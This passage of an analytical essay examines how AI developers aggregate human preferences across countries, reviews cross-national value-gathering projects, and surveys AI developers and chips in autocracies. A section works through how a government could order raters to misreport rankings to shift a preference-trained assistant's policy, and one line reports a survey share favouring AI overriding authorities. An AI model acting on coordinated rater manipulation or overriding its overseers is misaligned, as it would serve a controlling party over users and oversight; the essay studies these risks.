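where β measures how reliably people pick the answer they like better. At β = 5, someone who values one answer fully and the other not at all picks correctly more than 99% of the time. The formula then gives about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only 40% of the satisfaction that was available. For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues can rule out only losses larger than the square of that number, about 6.4.

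These are worst cases, not measurements of real chatbots. The 2.5 comes from a case where a small minority cares intensely about one answer, everyone else mildly prefers the others, and the groups are sized so that every comparison splits evenly. A dissident minority facing arrest could look like this in the data. According to research that Halpern and colleagues review, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one would help because, under certain assumptions, it reveals how common each type of person is.

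### When a government organises the answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-bloc example, a government that controlled the Y bloc could have its raters misreport to stop the assistant from writing criticism.

Honest answers produce Z. The government's citizens already rank Y first, so they can't help Y by praising it more. But the government can tell some of them to report Y > X > Z, which means pretending to prefer free criticism of governments to criticism with a reply attached. If a share m of the whole world's population does this, the scores become:

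- X: 0.75 + m
- Y: 1.10
- Z: 1.15 − m

Y scores higher than Z when m is above 5% and higher than X when m is below 35%, so the government has to instruct more than a ninth of its citizens but fewer than seven ninths. If it instructed all of them, X would win with 1.20 points, and the assistant would write whatever attacks users asked for. The instructions reverse the order of Y and Z, although nobody has changed which of the two they rank higher. The government is exploiting a failure of independence, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

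Scattered citizens could hardly do the same. One person's answer moves a score by less than a billionth, and that person doesn't know what others will report or whether too few or too many of them are also misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues observe that this uncertainty may weaken the temptation to misreport, though developers can't count on it. A government can run its own poll, work out how many people need to misreport, order them to do it and check that they obey. It needs only a small number if the developer asks a sample instead of the whole world. In a project with as many raters as Ali and colleagues had, 55 people would be enough. A government might not need real people if it could register false accounts.

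In this case the deception gives a majority an outcome it likes better, since 65% prefer Y to Z. The X bloc could have brought about the same result if a quarter of its members had put Y first. But they would have had to find each other and agree on a plan, and many autocracies prevent strangers from associating freely. The objection is that the government gets this power, and it applies even if the government uses the power well.

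Real countries are also smaller than the Y bloc. China and India each have about 17 or 18% of the world's people, and every other country has less than 5%. In a poll that counted everyone equally, any government except China's or India's would need allies to shift a result by the margin in this example, although fewer people could change a closer result.

Rules that reward honesty give less protection here than they seem to. Suppose people rated from 0 to 10 how willing the assistant should be to criticise governments, and the developer took the median. Nobody would gain by exaggerating their own view. But the theorems about honesty cover voters who lie to get what they want, not preference falsification by citizens under orders. If the whole Y bloc reported 0, the median would fall to a level that about 90% of everyone else considered too low.

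### Whose answers count for how much

So far every person has counted equally. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as the standard democratic condition, but they leave open whether AI developers must follow it. With these three rankings, Z beats Y in the Borda count only if the Z bloc holds more than a third of the total weight. It holds 35%, so taking two percentage points away from it would change the winner.

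If each person gets equal weight, people in autocracies hold 74% of the total by V-Dem's figures, or 57% if India counts as a democracy. They hold that weight themselves if they can answer freely, but where a government can dictate the answers, its ruler gets the weight of everyone he rules.

Counting by state gives a more even split. V-Dem classifies 92 of 179 countries (51%) as autocracies. The United Nations has 193 members, and most of those missing from V-Dem's list are small democracies, so democracies would probably have a narrow majority there. In the earlier invented poll about helping with satire, counting by person gave 48% support. Giving each of V-Dem's countries the same weight raises support to 55%. But someone in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 inhabitants, would then count for more than 100,000 times as much as someone in India. If governments cast the votes, as they do at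 the United Nations, their citizens would have no direct say.

Purchasing power produces yet another order. The output figures below are approximate and follow the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025.

| Country | Share of world population | Share of UN votes | Share of world output, adjusted for local prices | Share of world output, at market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17% | 0.5% | 20% | 17% |
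| India | 18% | 0.5% | 8% | 4% |
| United States | 4% | 0.5% | 15% | 26% |

Weighting by wealth favours rich countries, whether or not they are democracies. Compared with weighting by population, China keeps about the same weight, the Gulf monarchies gain a great deal, and India and most of Africa lose. China ranks ahead of the United States when the figures are adjusted for local prices, but behind it at market exchange rates. Few people would defend weighting by wealth as a way to settle moral questions, but a company that listens mainly to paying customers does something close to it.

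Counting by user favours people who are online. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. The result also depends on where a product is offered. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so a count of its users leaves out most of that country's 1.4 billion people. If everyone else in the world used it equally, autocracies' share would fall from 74% to about 69%. The real share is probably lower, since internet access is poorest in poor countries and many of those are autocracies. A Chinese company that counted its own users would include a very different group of people.

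### Agreement, protection and bargaining

Requiring agreement across groups is one way to keep a large or well-organised bloc from deciding everything. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, publishes a note only when people who usually disagree find it helpful. A developer could likewise adopt a policy only if a majority of every bloc supported it.

In the three-bloc example, this rule produces no decision. The Y bloc objects to replacing Y with X, the Z bloc to replacing Z with Y, and the X bloc to replacing X with Z. The assistant would keep doing whatever it already does, which the developer chose. The rule also gives each group a veto regardless of its size, so a government that controlled the answers of one small group could block any change, even if that group made up less than 5% of the world's population.

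Another approach is to protect whoever would do worst. A developer who has only people's rankings could choose the policy that the fewest people rank last, which is Z, ranked last by 20%. But this may be the wrong choice if Z is a disaster for those 20% and the others would hardly notice the difference between the policies. To find out, the developer has to compare how badly people would be affected, which gives groups a reason to overstate their suffering. Strictly protecting the worst-off group would also require giving up any benefit to most people, however large, to spare that group a small loss.

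One compromise between helping the worst off and raising the average is to multiply people's benefits instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues describe one policy that gives everyone a benefit of 2, and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both policies have the same average, but multiplying the two halves' benefits gives 4 for the even policy and 3 for the uneven one, so this rule favours the even one. The rule also needs more information than one comparison from each person.

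The mathematician John Nash applied the same multiplication to bargaining. In his solution, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get with no deal. Suppose each bloc values its first choice at 1, its second at 0.5 and its last at 0, and would get 0 without an agreement. The blocs may also agree to use each policy for some share of requests. Nash's solution is then to use each policy for a third of requests, even though the blocs differ in size.

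If the Y bloc has its own AI industry and would still get 0.4 without a deal, the solution shifts to 60% Y, 33% Z and 7% X. The bloc's values and size have not changed, but it gets more because it would lose less if talks failed. Bargaining therefore favours states that can build their own AI systems, whether or not they are democracies. An agreement on these terms may be more likely to last, since no party would do better by leaving it. But it is a poor measure of what humanity values, because people in countries with no AI industry have the least to bargain with.

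### Keeping more than one answer

The developer could also use a mix of answers instead of picking a single winner. A rule called maximal lotteries chooses a mix that no other mix would beat in an average head-to-head comparison. In the example, it uses X for 30% of requests, Y for 60% and Z for 10%. Gölz and colleagues found that a training method built on this idea, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. The guarantee holds even when developers limit how far training may move the model from its starting point. Under that limit, the loss from standard training can grow exponentially with β.

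A government could manipulate this rule too, but it would have to order people to give a different false ranking. If a tenth of the world's people falsely ranked X above Z, which worked against the Borda count, Y's share would drop from 60% to 50%. If they falsely ranked Z above Y instead, Y's share would rise to 75%. Users may dislike the rule because two of them could make the same request and get different treatment by chance.

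Showing several answers side by side or letting each user choose avoids relying on luck. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Variety also does not suit every question. If one version of an assistant will help to make a biological weapon, people are still at risk even if every other version refuses.

Conitzer and colleagues consider building a separate system for each country from its own citizens' answers. They worry that systems with different goals might come into conflict, and suggest avoiding this where possible. A more immediate problem for someone like Mara, who praises censorship because she is afraid, is that a system built from her country's answers would treat the censor's views as hers. Conitzer and colleagues also describe collecting everyone's answers first, then grouping people who answered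 alike. That could put Mara together with people in other countries who share her opinions, but only if she felt safe enough to express them.

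## Attempts to gather values for AI across countries

Over the past decade, researchers and AI companies have asked people in many countries how AI should behave. Most recruited participants online, which made it cheap to reach dozens of countries but limited who could answer. The projects that came closest to changing a language model included few people in autocracies and, judging by their country lists, nobody living in a closed autocracy.

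### Early projects

In 2016 a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the largest project, the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young, male and educated. The team estimated how much each feature of a dilemma, such as a victim's age, changed people's choices, and then compared countries. Most people would spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, so the difference did not follow regime type. No carmaker is known to have changed its software because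 of the results.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 existing questions in the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. They put the questions to a language model and compared its answers with existing responses from people in each country. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers told it to answer as someone from China or Russia would, its answers became more like those of respondents there, but sometimes reflected stereotypes. The project did not retrain any model.

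For the PRISM dataset (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, which finds participants for online studies. The participants chatted with 21 language models about topics they chose, including controversial ones, and scored the replies. The team published each person's scores with a profile of that person, rather than combining the scores into one verdict. They found that changing who was in the sample could change which model ranked highest. They left training models on the data to other developers.

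Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, then used public answers to train a model. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), they asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, which rules an AI should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Polis sorted them into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Like the multiplication rule described earlier, this favours statements with similar support in both groups.

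The researchers turned the highest-scoring statements into a list of principles and trained a model on it. About half the ideas in the list were also in Anthropic's own. The new model did as well as a standard one on tests of language and mathematics and showed less social bias. However, it was a research model, and Peter and Devlin (2025) point out in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in later models. They class this project and similar ones as consultation because participants gave their views but had no power over the final model.

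### Global Dialogues

In its later, more international Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asks roughly 1,000 people about AI about every two months. It has held eight rounds. Prolific recruits the participants by region, in proportion to population, so Southeast Asia, with 8.5% of the world's people, gets 8.5% of the places. In regions where participants are hard to find, places are filled first come, first served from any country in the region, according to Banks (2025), *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, a case study published by Prolific.

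Participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* spend about half an hour on Remesh, a platform that translates between seven languages. They answer open questions and vote on other people's answers, and an algorithm uses the votes to rank the answers by how widely people are likely to agree with them. The questions come from the organisers and from partners, who can include AI companies and governments, according to the *Global Dialogues* page.

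Some results from the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers seven survey rounds, bear directly on how an assistant should behave. In it, 73% of people wanted active steps to discourage children from becoming attached to AI. About 55% trusted chatbots, but only 34% trusted the companies that make them. And 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates that this would lead to a better outcome.

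The most quoted figure, 58%, is harder to interpret because three sources describe it differently. Banks gives it as the share of people who trust their chatbot, compared with 30% who trust their elected representatives. *How the World Lives with AI* gives it as the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives it as the share who think AI could make better decisions for them than local representatives could, but *How the World Lives with AI* puts that share at 37%. Banks's version is the most plausible, because it is close to the 55% who trusted chatbots over the whole year. Even on that reading, distrust of "elected representatives" means something different in a country where elections are unfair.

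Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, checked how well the first seven rounds match the world's population. Their score is

1 − ½ × (sum over all groups of |share of sample − share of world population|)

A perfect match scores 1. By country, Global Dialogues averages 0.60, which means 40% of participants would have to live in other countries for the sample to match the world. The World Values Survey scores much lower, at 0.31 according to the Collective Intelligence Project, because it takes similar numbers of people from large and small countries and leaves many countries out.

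Global Dialogues scores 0.76 by region but only 0.60 by country, so much of the mismatch is between countries in the same region, which can have very different governments. For example, more than four in five East Asians live in China, but a sample could fill East Asia's places with people from Japan or South Korea. A sample with nobody from a closed autocracy could still score 0.72 by country, because those states have 28% of the world's people. The score of 0.60 therefore doesn't show that anyone from a closed autocracy took part.

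The project's organisers say that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the results, mostly to test assumptions and decide what to evaluate. They also say that the project's evaluations influenced how companies tuned their models, but don't name a model or describe how its behaviour changed. A company could have made such a change without announcing it, but outsiders have no way to trace it to the participants.

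### OpenAI's rules and Meta's ratings

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI ran pilot studies, which it mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and then recruited about 1,000 people for the work described in *Collective alignment* (2025). Participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third of the participants in the United States, and had to be able to read English.

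Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects without having read the Model Spec, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and compared the results. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

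The 80% is weaker evidence of agreement with the Spec than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model interpreting it had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that earlier training rather than the Spec's wording. OpenAI also chose the requests and generated the answers, so participants could only disagree about what it showed them.

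Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After internal reviews, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviews covered risks that a participant judging one answer might not think about, such as political persuasion targeted at huge numbers of people. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public feedback is one of several sources of changes, staff approve the final text, and the company's released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. So the public changed OpenAI's rules, but it isn't clear how much this changed what ChatGPT tells people.

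Meta's Community Alignment project dealt with the problem of who writes the answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. The respondents' preferred answers varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. The models tended to favour secular values and individual self-expression, while many respondents preferred other values.

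If someone asks whether to take a job far from their ageing parents and a model generates four answers that all stress personal choice, raters who put family duty first can't choose one that reflects their view. Training on their ratings then can't teach the model what they want. The team therefore prompted the model to produce answers that differed from one another. They collected almost 200,000 comparisons this way from people in the same five countries, and published them for anyone to train on. Meta has not said publicly how much the data shaped its own models.

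### Where the participants lived

This table sorts participants' countries of residence by V-Dem's categories for 2025. For comparison, 28% of the world's people live in closed autocracies.

| Project | Democracies | Electoral autocracies | Closed autocracies | Share of participants in closed autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Many | Many, including Russia | Several, including China | No published figure |
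| GlobalOpinionQA (existing surveys) | Many | Many, including Russia | Several, including China | Varies by question |
| PRISM | Most, with the largest groups in the UK and US | No published count | No published count | No published figure |
| *Collective Constitutional AI* | United States | None | None | 0% |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | At least 16 of 19 | India, Mexico | None identified | Probably 0% |
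| Community Alignment | Brazil, France, Italy, United States | India | None | 0% |
| Global Dialogues | Many | Several | No published count | No published figure |

The OpenAI row is partly inferred. The company names nine countries of residence, and a footnote seems to list nine more, which leaves one unidentified. A longer footnote includes China, Iran, Russia and Syria, but it appears to list participants' countries of origin, since OpenAI says they originally came from more than 50 countries.

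PRISM has the same difference between origin and residence, as its participants were born in 75 countries but lived in about half as many. Someone who grew up in Iran and now lives in London can speak more freely than people still in Tehran, and may know a great deal about their lives. But emigrants often differ in income and education from those who stay, and some left because they disagreed with the government. Counting them as participants "from" Iran makes a sample look broader than it is.

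If India counts as a democracy, Community Alignment included no autocracies, and the only identifiable autocracy where OpenAI's participants lived was Mexico, which V-Dem treats as a borderline case.

### Could people in China, Russia and Iran take part?

People in China and Russia could use the Moral Machine, which was available in Chinese and Russian. The American and five-country samples excluded residents of all three countries by design, and there is no sign that OpenAI's project included any. It isn't public whether Global Dialogues did. Banks mentions that Prolific had limited access to some countries but doesn't name the countries.

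A Western company would find it hard to recruit in these countries through its usual channels. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in any of them. It could still survey people there, but it has less reason to, and fewer of them would have used its product. Paying participants would also be difficult. PayPal, which Prolific has long used for payments, suspended its services in Russia in 2022 and has never served Iran, which is under American sanctions.

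The law can also put researchers or participants at risk. Chinese rules from 2004 require foreign organisations to work through a licensed local agency and get approval for social surveys. Russia can prosecute people who take part in the activities of foreign organisations it has declared "undesirable". In 2003 an Iranian court jailed pollsters whose survey found that about three quarters of respondents wanted talks with the United States.

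Surveys are still possible despite these obstacles. The United Nations Development Programme included China and Russia in its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, for which a polling company interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, mostly by telephone. The World Values Survey has interviewed people in Iran. In its 2026 World Poll, Gallup is asking people in more than 140 countries whether they are aware of AI, how they use it and what they think of it, according to Lau and Nugroho in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. These surveys are mainly about how people use AI and what they expect from it. An approved local agency might refuse to ask more politically sensitive questions, such as whether a chatbot should help someone criticise the president.

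### Where answers differ and where they agree

The projects meant to shape AI models generally report results by country or region, not by type of government. Other surveys show some large differences between countries. In the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought AI products did more good than harm. In Canada, the United States and the Netherlands, 36% to 40% did.

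Those countries are at the two ends of the range, though, and differ in much more than their governments. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. V-Dem counts Malaysia as a democracy and the other three as autocracies. Their similar answers suggest that something about the region matters more than regime type on this question. Japan, a democracy near China, has some of the lowest rates of agreement with the survey's statements about AI.

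Answers to broader questions about values don't divide neatly by regime either. In the most recent completed wave of the World Values Survey, about 63% of people in China said that most people can be trusted, compared with 23% in Russia and 15% in Iran, which are also autocracies. Among democracies, the figure was 37% in the United States and 7% in Brazil.

People under different regimes also agree on some moral questions. The Moral Machine team asked 70,000 people in 42 countries, including China, about three versions of a dilemma in which killing one person saves five. Overall, 81% would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person, while 51% would push a man off a footbridge to stop it. People in every country ranked the three versions in the same order, although levels of support varied. An assistant that treated the footbridge case as worse would match the majority's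 judgement almost anywhere.

Similar attitudes can also produce opposite demands. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China about whom people trust to govern AI. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival's least. A developer who pooled these answers would find the same loyalty on both sides but no agreement about who should govern AI. Chinese respondents may have overstated their trust in their own government, since the list experiments described earlier suggest that people in China exaggerate their trust in the central government by around 14 points.

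This evidence is thin, but it gives little support to the idea that people in autocracies share a distinct set of values that an AI would have to accommodate. Most of the questions were about optimism, trust or general morality. There are hardly any comparable answers from closed autocracies about political speech, where OpenAI found some of its largest disagreements.

### People the online panels miss

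Even in the countries they cover, online panels reach mostly city dwellers. Global Dialogues scores 0.63 for urban-rural balance, which implies that about 8% of its participants lived in the countryside, compared with roughly 45% of the world's population in the figures Hadfield and Konya used. Afrobarometer, which interviews people in person, scores 0.94 on the same measure for the African countries it covers.

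Researchers can give more weight to participants from underrepresented groups. If a country with 17% of the world's population supplied only 2% of the sample, each of its participants would count eight and a half times. But then a few people's quirks have a large effect on the result. Hadfield and Konya calculate that after weighting by country, sex and age, a typical round of about 1,000 people is only as precise as a random sample of 189, with a margin of error of about seven points. Weighting by country and by urban or rural residence reduces the equivalent sample to 96 people and raises the margin of error to ten points. Weighting can't correct for the absence of a group that has no participants.

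The 2.2 billion people who are offline, disproportionately the poorest, can't join an online panel. Language excludes others. OpenAI and PRISM required English, and even offering seven languages leaves out many people. Recruiting more widely also creates new problems. *From WEIRD to GREAT?* found that participants on two platforms that recruit beyond rich Western countries failed more attention checks than participants on established platforms such as Prolific. Some of those failures may come from unfamiliar wording rather than carelessness.

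Smaller projects have consulted people directly. For *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (2025), Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues held discussions lasting several hours with ordinary people in Germany, Japan and Nigeria, which V-Dem then still classed as an autocracy. *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority* (Boy, 2025) describes participatory exercises that the UNDP ran in 16 countries. Such meetings can include people who would never join a panel, but they offer no anonymity.

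People who fear surveillance are the hardest to reach, because the steps that make a sample trustworthy can discourage them from taking part. Prolific checks participants' identities and needs a way to pay them, which leaves a record linking a person to a study. A telephone survey reaches people without internet access, but the interviewer already has their number.

Two surveys of Iranians in 2020 show how much a survey's method can affect its results. In the World Values Survey, which used interviewers, more than 95% of respondents said they were Muslim. GAMAAN, a research group based in the Netherlands, spread an anonymous online questionnaire through social media, and about 40% of its respondents said they were Muslim. Leaving Islam can carry severe penalties in Iran, so some people probably lied to the interviewers. But people unhappy with religious rule were more likely to see GAMAAN's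 questionnaire and fill it in, and its respondents were more urban and educated than the population. The true figure is unknown but probably lies between the two.

The same uncertainty would affect any attempt to collect values for AI in such a country. Weighting works only if the people who took part think like others of the same age, sex and region who didn't, and they don't if people with certain views are too afraid to join. A panel in Mara's country could include many women of her age from her city, but if she and others who secretly oppose censorship stay away, giving more weight to the women who did join would not add the missing views.

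## Who builds AI in countries without democracy

Researchers struggle to survey people in autocracies about AI, but many of them already use AI developed there. According to official figures, more than 500 million people in China were using generative AI in mid-2025, mostly systems from Chinese companies.

Some AI developers in autocracies belong to their founders, and others to a state-controlled bank or a ruler's investment fund. The table lists the main developers, with V-Dem's category for each country.

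| Developer | Who controls it | Base models | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi (China, closed autocracy) | Founders and investors, under regulators who can order changes | Their own | Nvidia's where they can get them, plus Huawei's and other Chinese chips |
| Sber (Russia, electoral autocracy) | The state | Its own, modelled on DeepSeek's | Western and Chinese |
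| Yandex, T-Bank and MTS (Russia) | Private owners who depend on the state's goodwill | Built on Alibaba's Qwen | Western and Chinese |
| G42 and the university MBZUAI (United Arab Emirates, closed autocracy) | Members of the ruling family and the Abu Dhabi government | Some their own, some built on American or Chinese models | American, under US licence |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia, closed autocracy) | A state fund that the crown prince chairs | Early versions built on Meta's Llama | American, under US licence |
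| Sarvam (India, electoral autocracy) | Founders and investors, with state subsidy | First a French model, later its own | American |
| AI Singapore (Singapore, electoral autocracy) | A publicly funded national programme | Built on American and Chinese models | American |

### Private companies in China

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). The company first took outside money in June 2026, when it raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, Liang put in about $3 billion himself. Most other investors had to put their money in a partnership that he manages and leave it there for five years.

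A government-backed AI fund invested about $150 million directly in DeepSeek on better terms than other investors, with voting rights and no lock-up, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which relays a Reuters report that Reuters could not independently verify. The CIW newsletter's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* concludes that anyone who does business with DeepSeek is now dealing with Beijing as well as Liang. But the fund can't outvote Liang, because $150 million is only about 0.3% of a company worth $50 billion, and the newsletter puts his control at roughly 84%. The state's share may have grown since, because state-backed institutions joined a round of nearly $16 billion in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

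The Chinese government can give a company orders without owning shares in it. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains that since March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China has made large platforms register the algorithms that could influence public opinion and report changes to them. Major updates can trigger a security review. Similar rules cover generative AI, including what content it may produce, and a company that defies the regulator risks losing its right to serve the public.

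The other large developers have different owners but face the same regulators. Alibaba and Xiaomi are listed companies. Moonshot is a start-up, and Alibaba is one of its investors. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University, and its early backers included local-government funds.

All five train their own base models, but not always on Chinese chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. But DeepSeek has helped Huawei adapt its chips to run powerful models, and the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, leaves open whether Meituan's claim is plausible.

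### Russia's layers of dependence

Sber is a state-controlled savings bank that turned itself into a technology group. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) names it as one of four companies that lead Russian AI development, along with Yandex, T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS. Yandex and T-Bank used to have more independent owners, but both ended up with investors the government approved of. All four companies need state licences and contracts.

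Sber says it trains its GigaChat model from scratch, though its engineers describe the design as modelled on DeepSeek's. The other three companies started from Qwen, a family of Alibaba models whose weights anyone can download and modify. YandexGPT 5 Pro, for example, is a Russian product built on a model that Alibaba trained in China. Russia's own AI chips are still years away, and the product runs on some mix of Chinese chips and Western ones that Russian buyers got before export controls or through smugglers.

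Russian companies depend on Alibaba mainly for future releases, because it can't take back weights they have already downloaded. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max, and if it stopped publishing weights altogether, Russian developers would have to keep working from older ones. Russian models are weak even with the help of Alibaba's weights. Kuteynikov and Popovets find that they don't appear on international leaderboards and rank well outside the top ten on Russian-language ones.

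### American chips in the Gulf

Ruling families in the Gulf are directly involved in AI companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42, in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. The Abu Dhabi government funds MBZUAI, a university named after the president. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up HUMAIN in 2025, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and the company. If the ruler of either country wanted a model to behave differently, anyone in these organisations would find it hard to refuse.

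Their technology comes from several countries. MBZUAI built its K2 Think model on Qwen in 2025, though it has also trained models of its own, and early versions of HUMAIN's Arabic model extended Meta's Llama 2. Both countries rely on the United States for chips. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. G42 is also building a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. A data centre like this brings computing power to an autocracy whose rulers control the land and the electricity but not the models that run there.

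Carnegie Endowment researchers observe that Gulf states use energy and capital to attract developers. This year's war in Iran made building there riskier. Alexander (2026) remains fairly optimistic in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, while Epoch AI thinks a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

### Public money in India and Singapore

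India's government pays for computing power and lets selected companies use it. One of them is Sarvam, a private start-up. It built an early model on top of a model from the French company Mistral, and in February 2026 it presented larger models that it says it trained from scratch. The government can attach conditions to its subsidy, but Indian companies do challenge official orders in court, with mixed results.

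AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, makes models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first models itself, then switched to adapting models from Meta and Google, and in late 2025 added Qwen. Its engineers choose whichever base model suits the region's languages. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it leaves the earlier decisions about the base model to its developer.

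### How far behind the best models are

The strongest open-weight models mostly come from China, so the gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how far Chinese developers trail American ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading open model in its data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, though the margins of error overlap. A preview of Alibaba's closed model Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, so China's closed models were no further ahead.

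Nearly matching the leading AI models seems to be much cheaper than developing them first. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. Later developers can copy published methods and use better software. They can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, but this makes them depend on the company they are trying to catch up with.

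The gap in hacking ability is harder to estimate. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares each open model with earlier closed models that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. For most of 2025, the institute had found gaps of six to ten months.

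These results cover only hacking, and AISI warns that they don't predict whether open models will match the large jump American models made in April 2026. Later tests suggest that Chinese developers haven't matched that jump. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American evaluation, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so comparing their figures can't show whether the gap is growing.

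### Chips and export controls

Computing power is far more unequally distributed than these scores. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Even if every chip outside the United States were in an autocracy, autocracies would have only 28% of this computing power, though 74% of the world's people live in them. Five American companies held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the United States depends on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026).

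The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, along with the equipment and memory needed to make them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei would fall further behind even though China's own memory production is growing. Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much fast memory for AI chips as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of about a hundredfold.

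Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If a GB300 does the work of about two and a half H100s, the American licences for the Gulf companies G42 and HUMAIN allow each to buy slightly more computing power than Huawei has at Horinger.

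Despite export controls, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. That is about a third of the country's total and eight times the capacity of Horinger, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips legally in foreign data centres.

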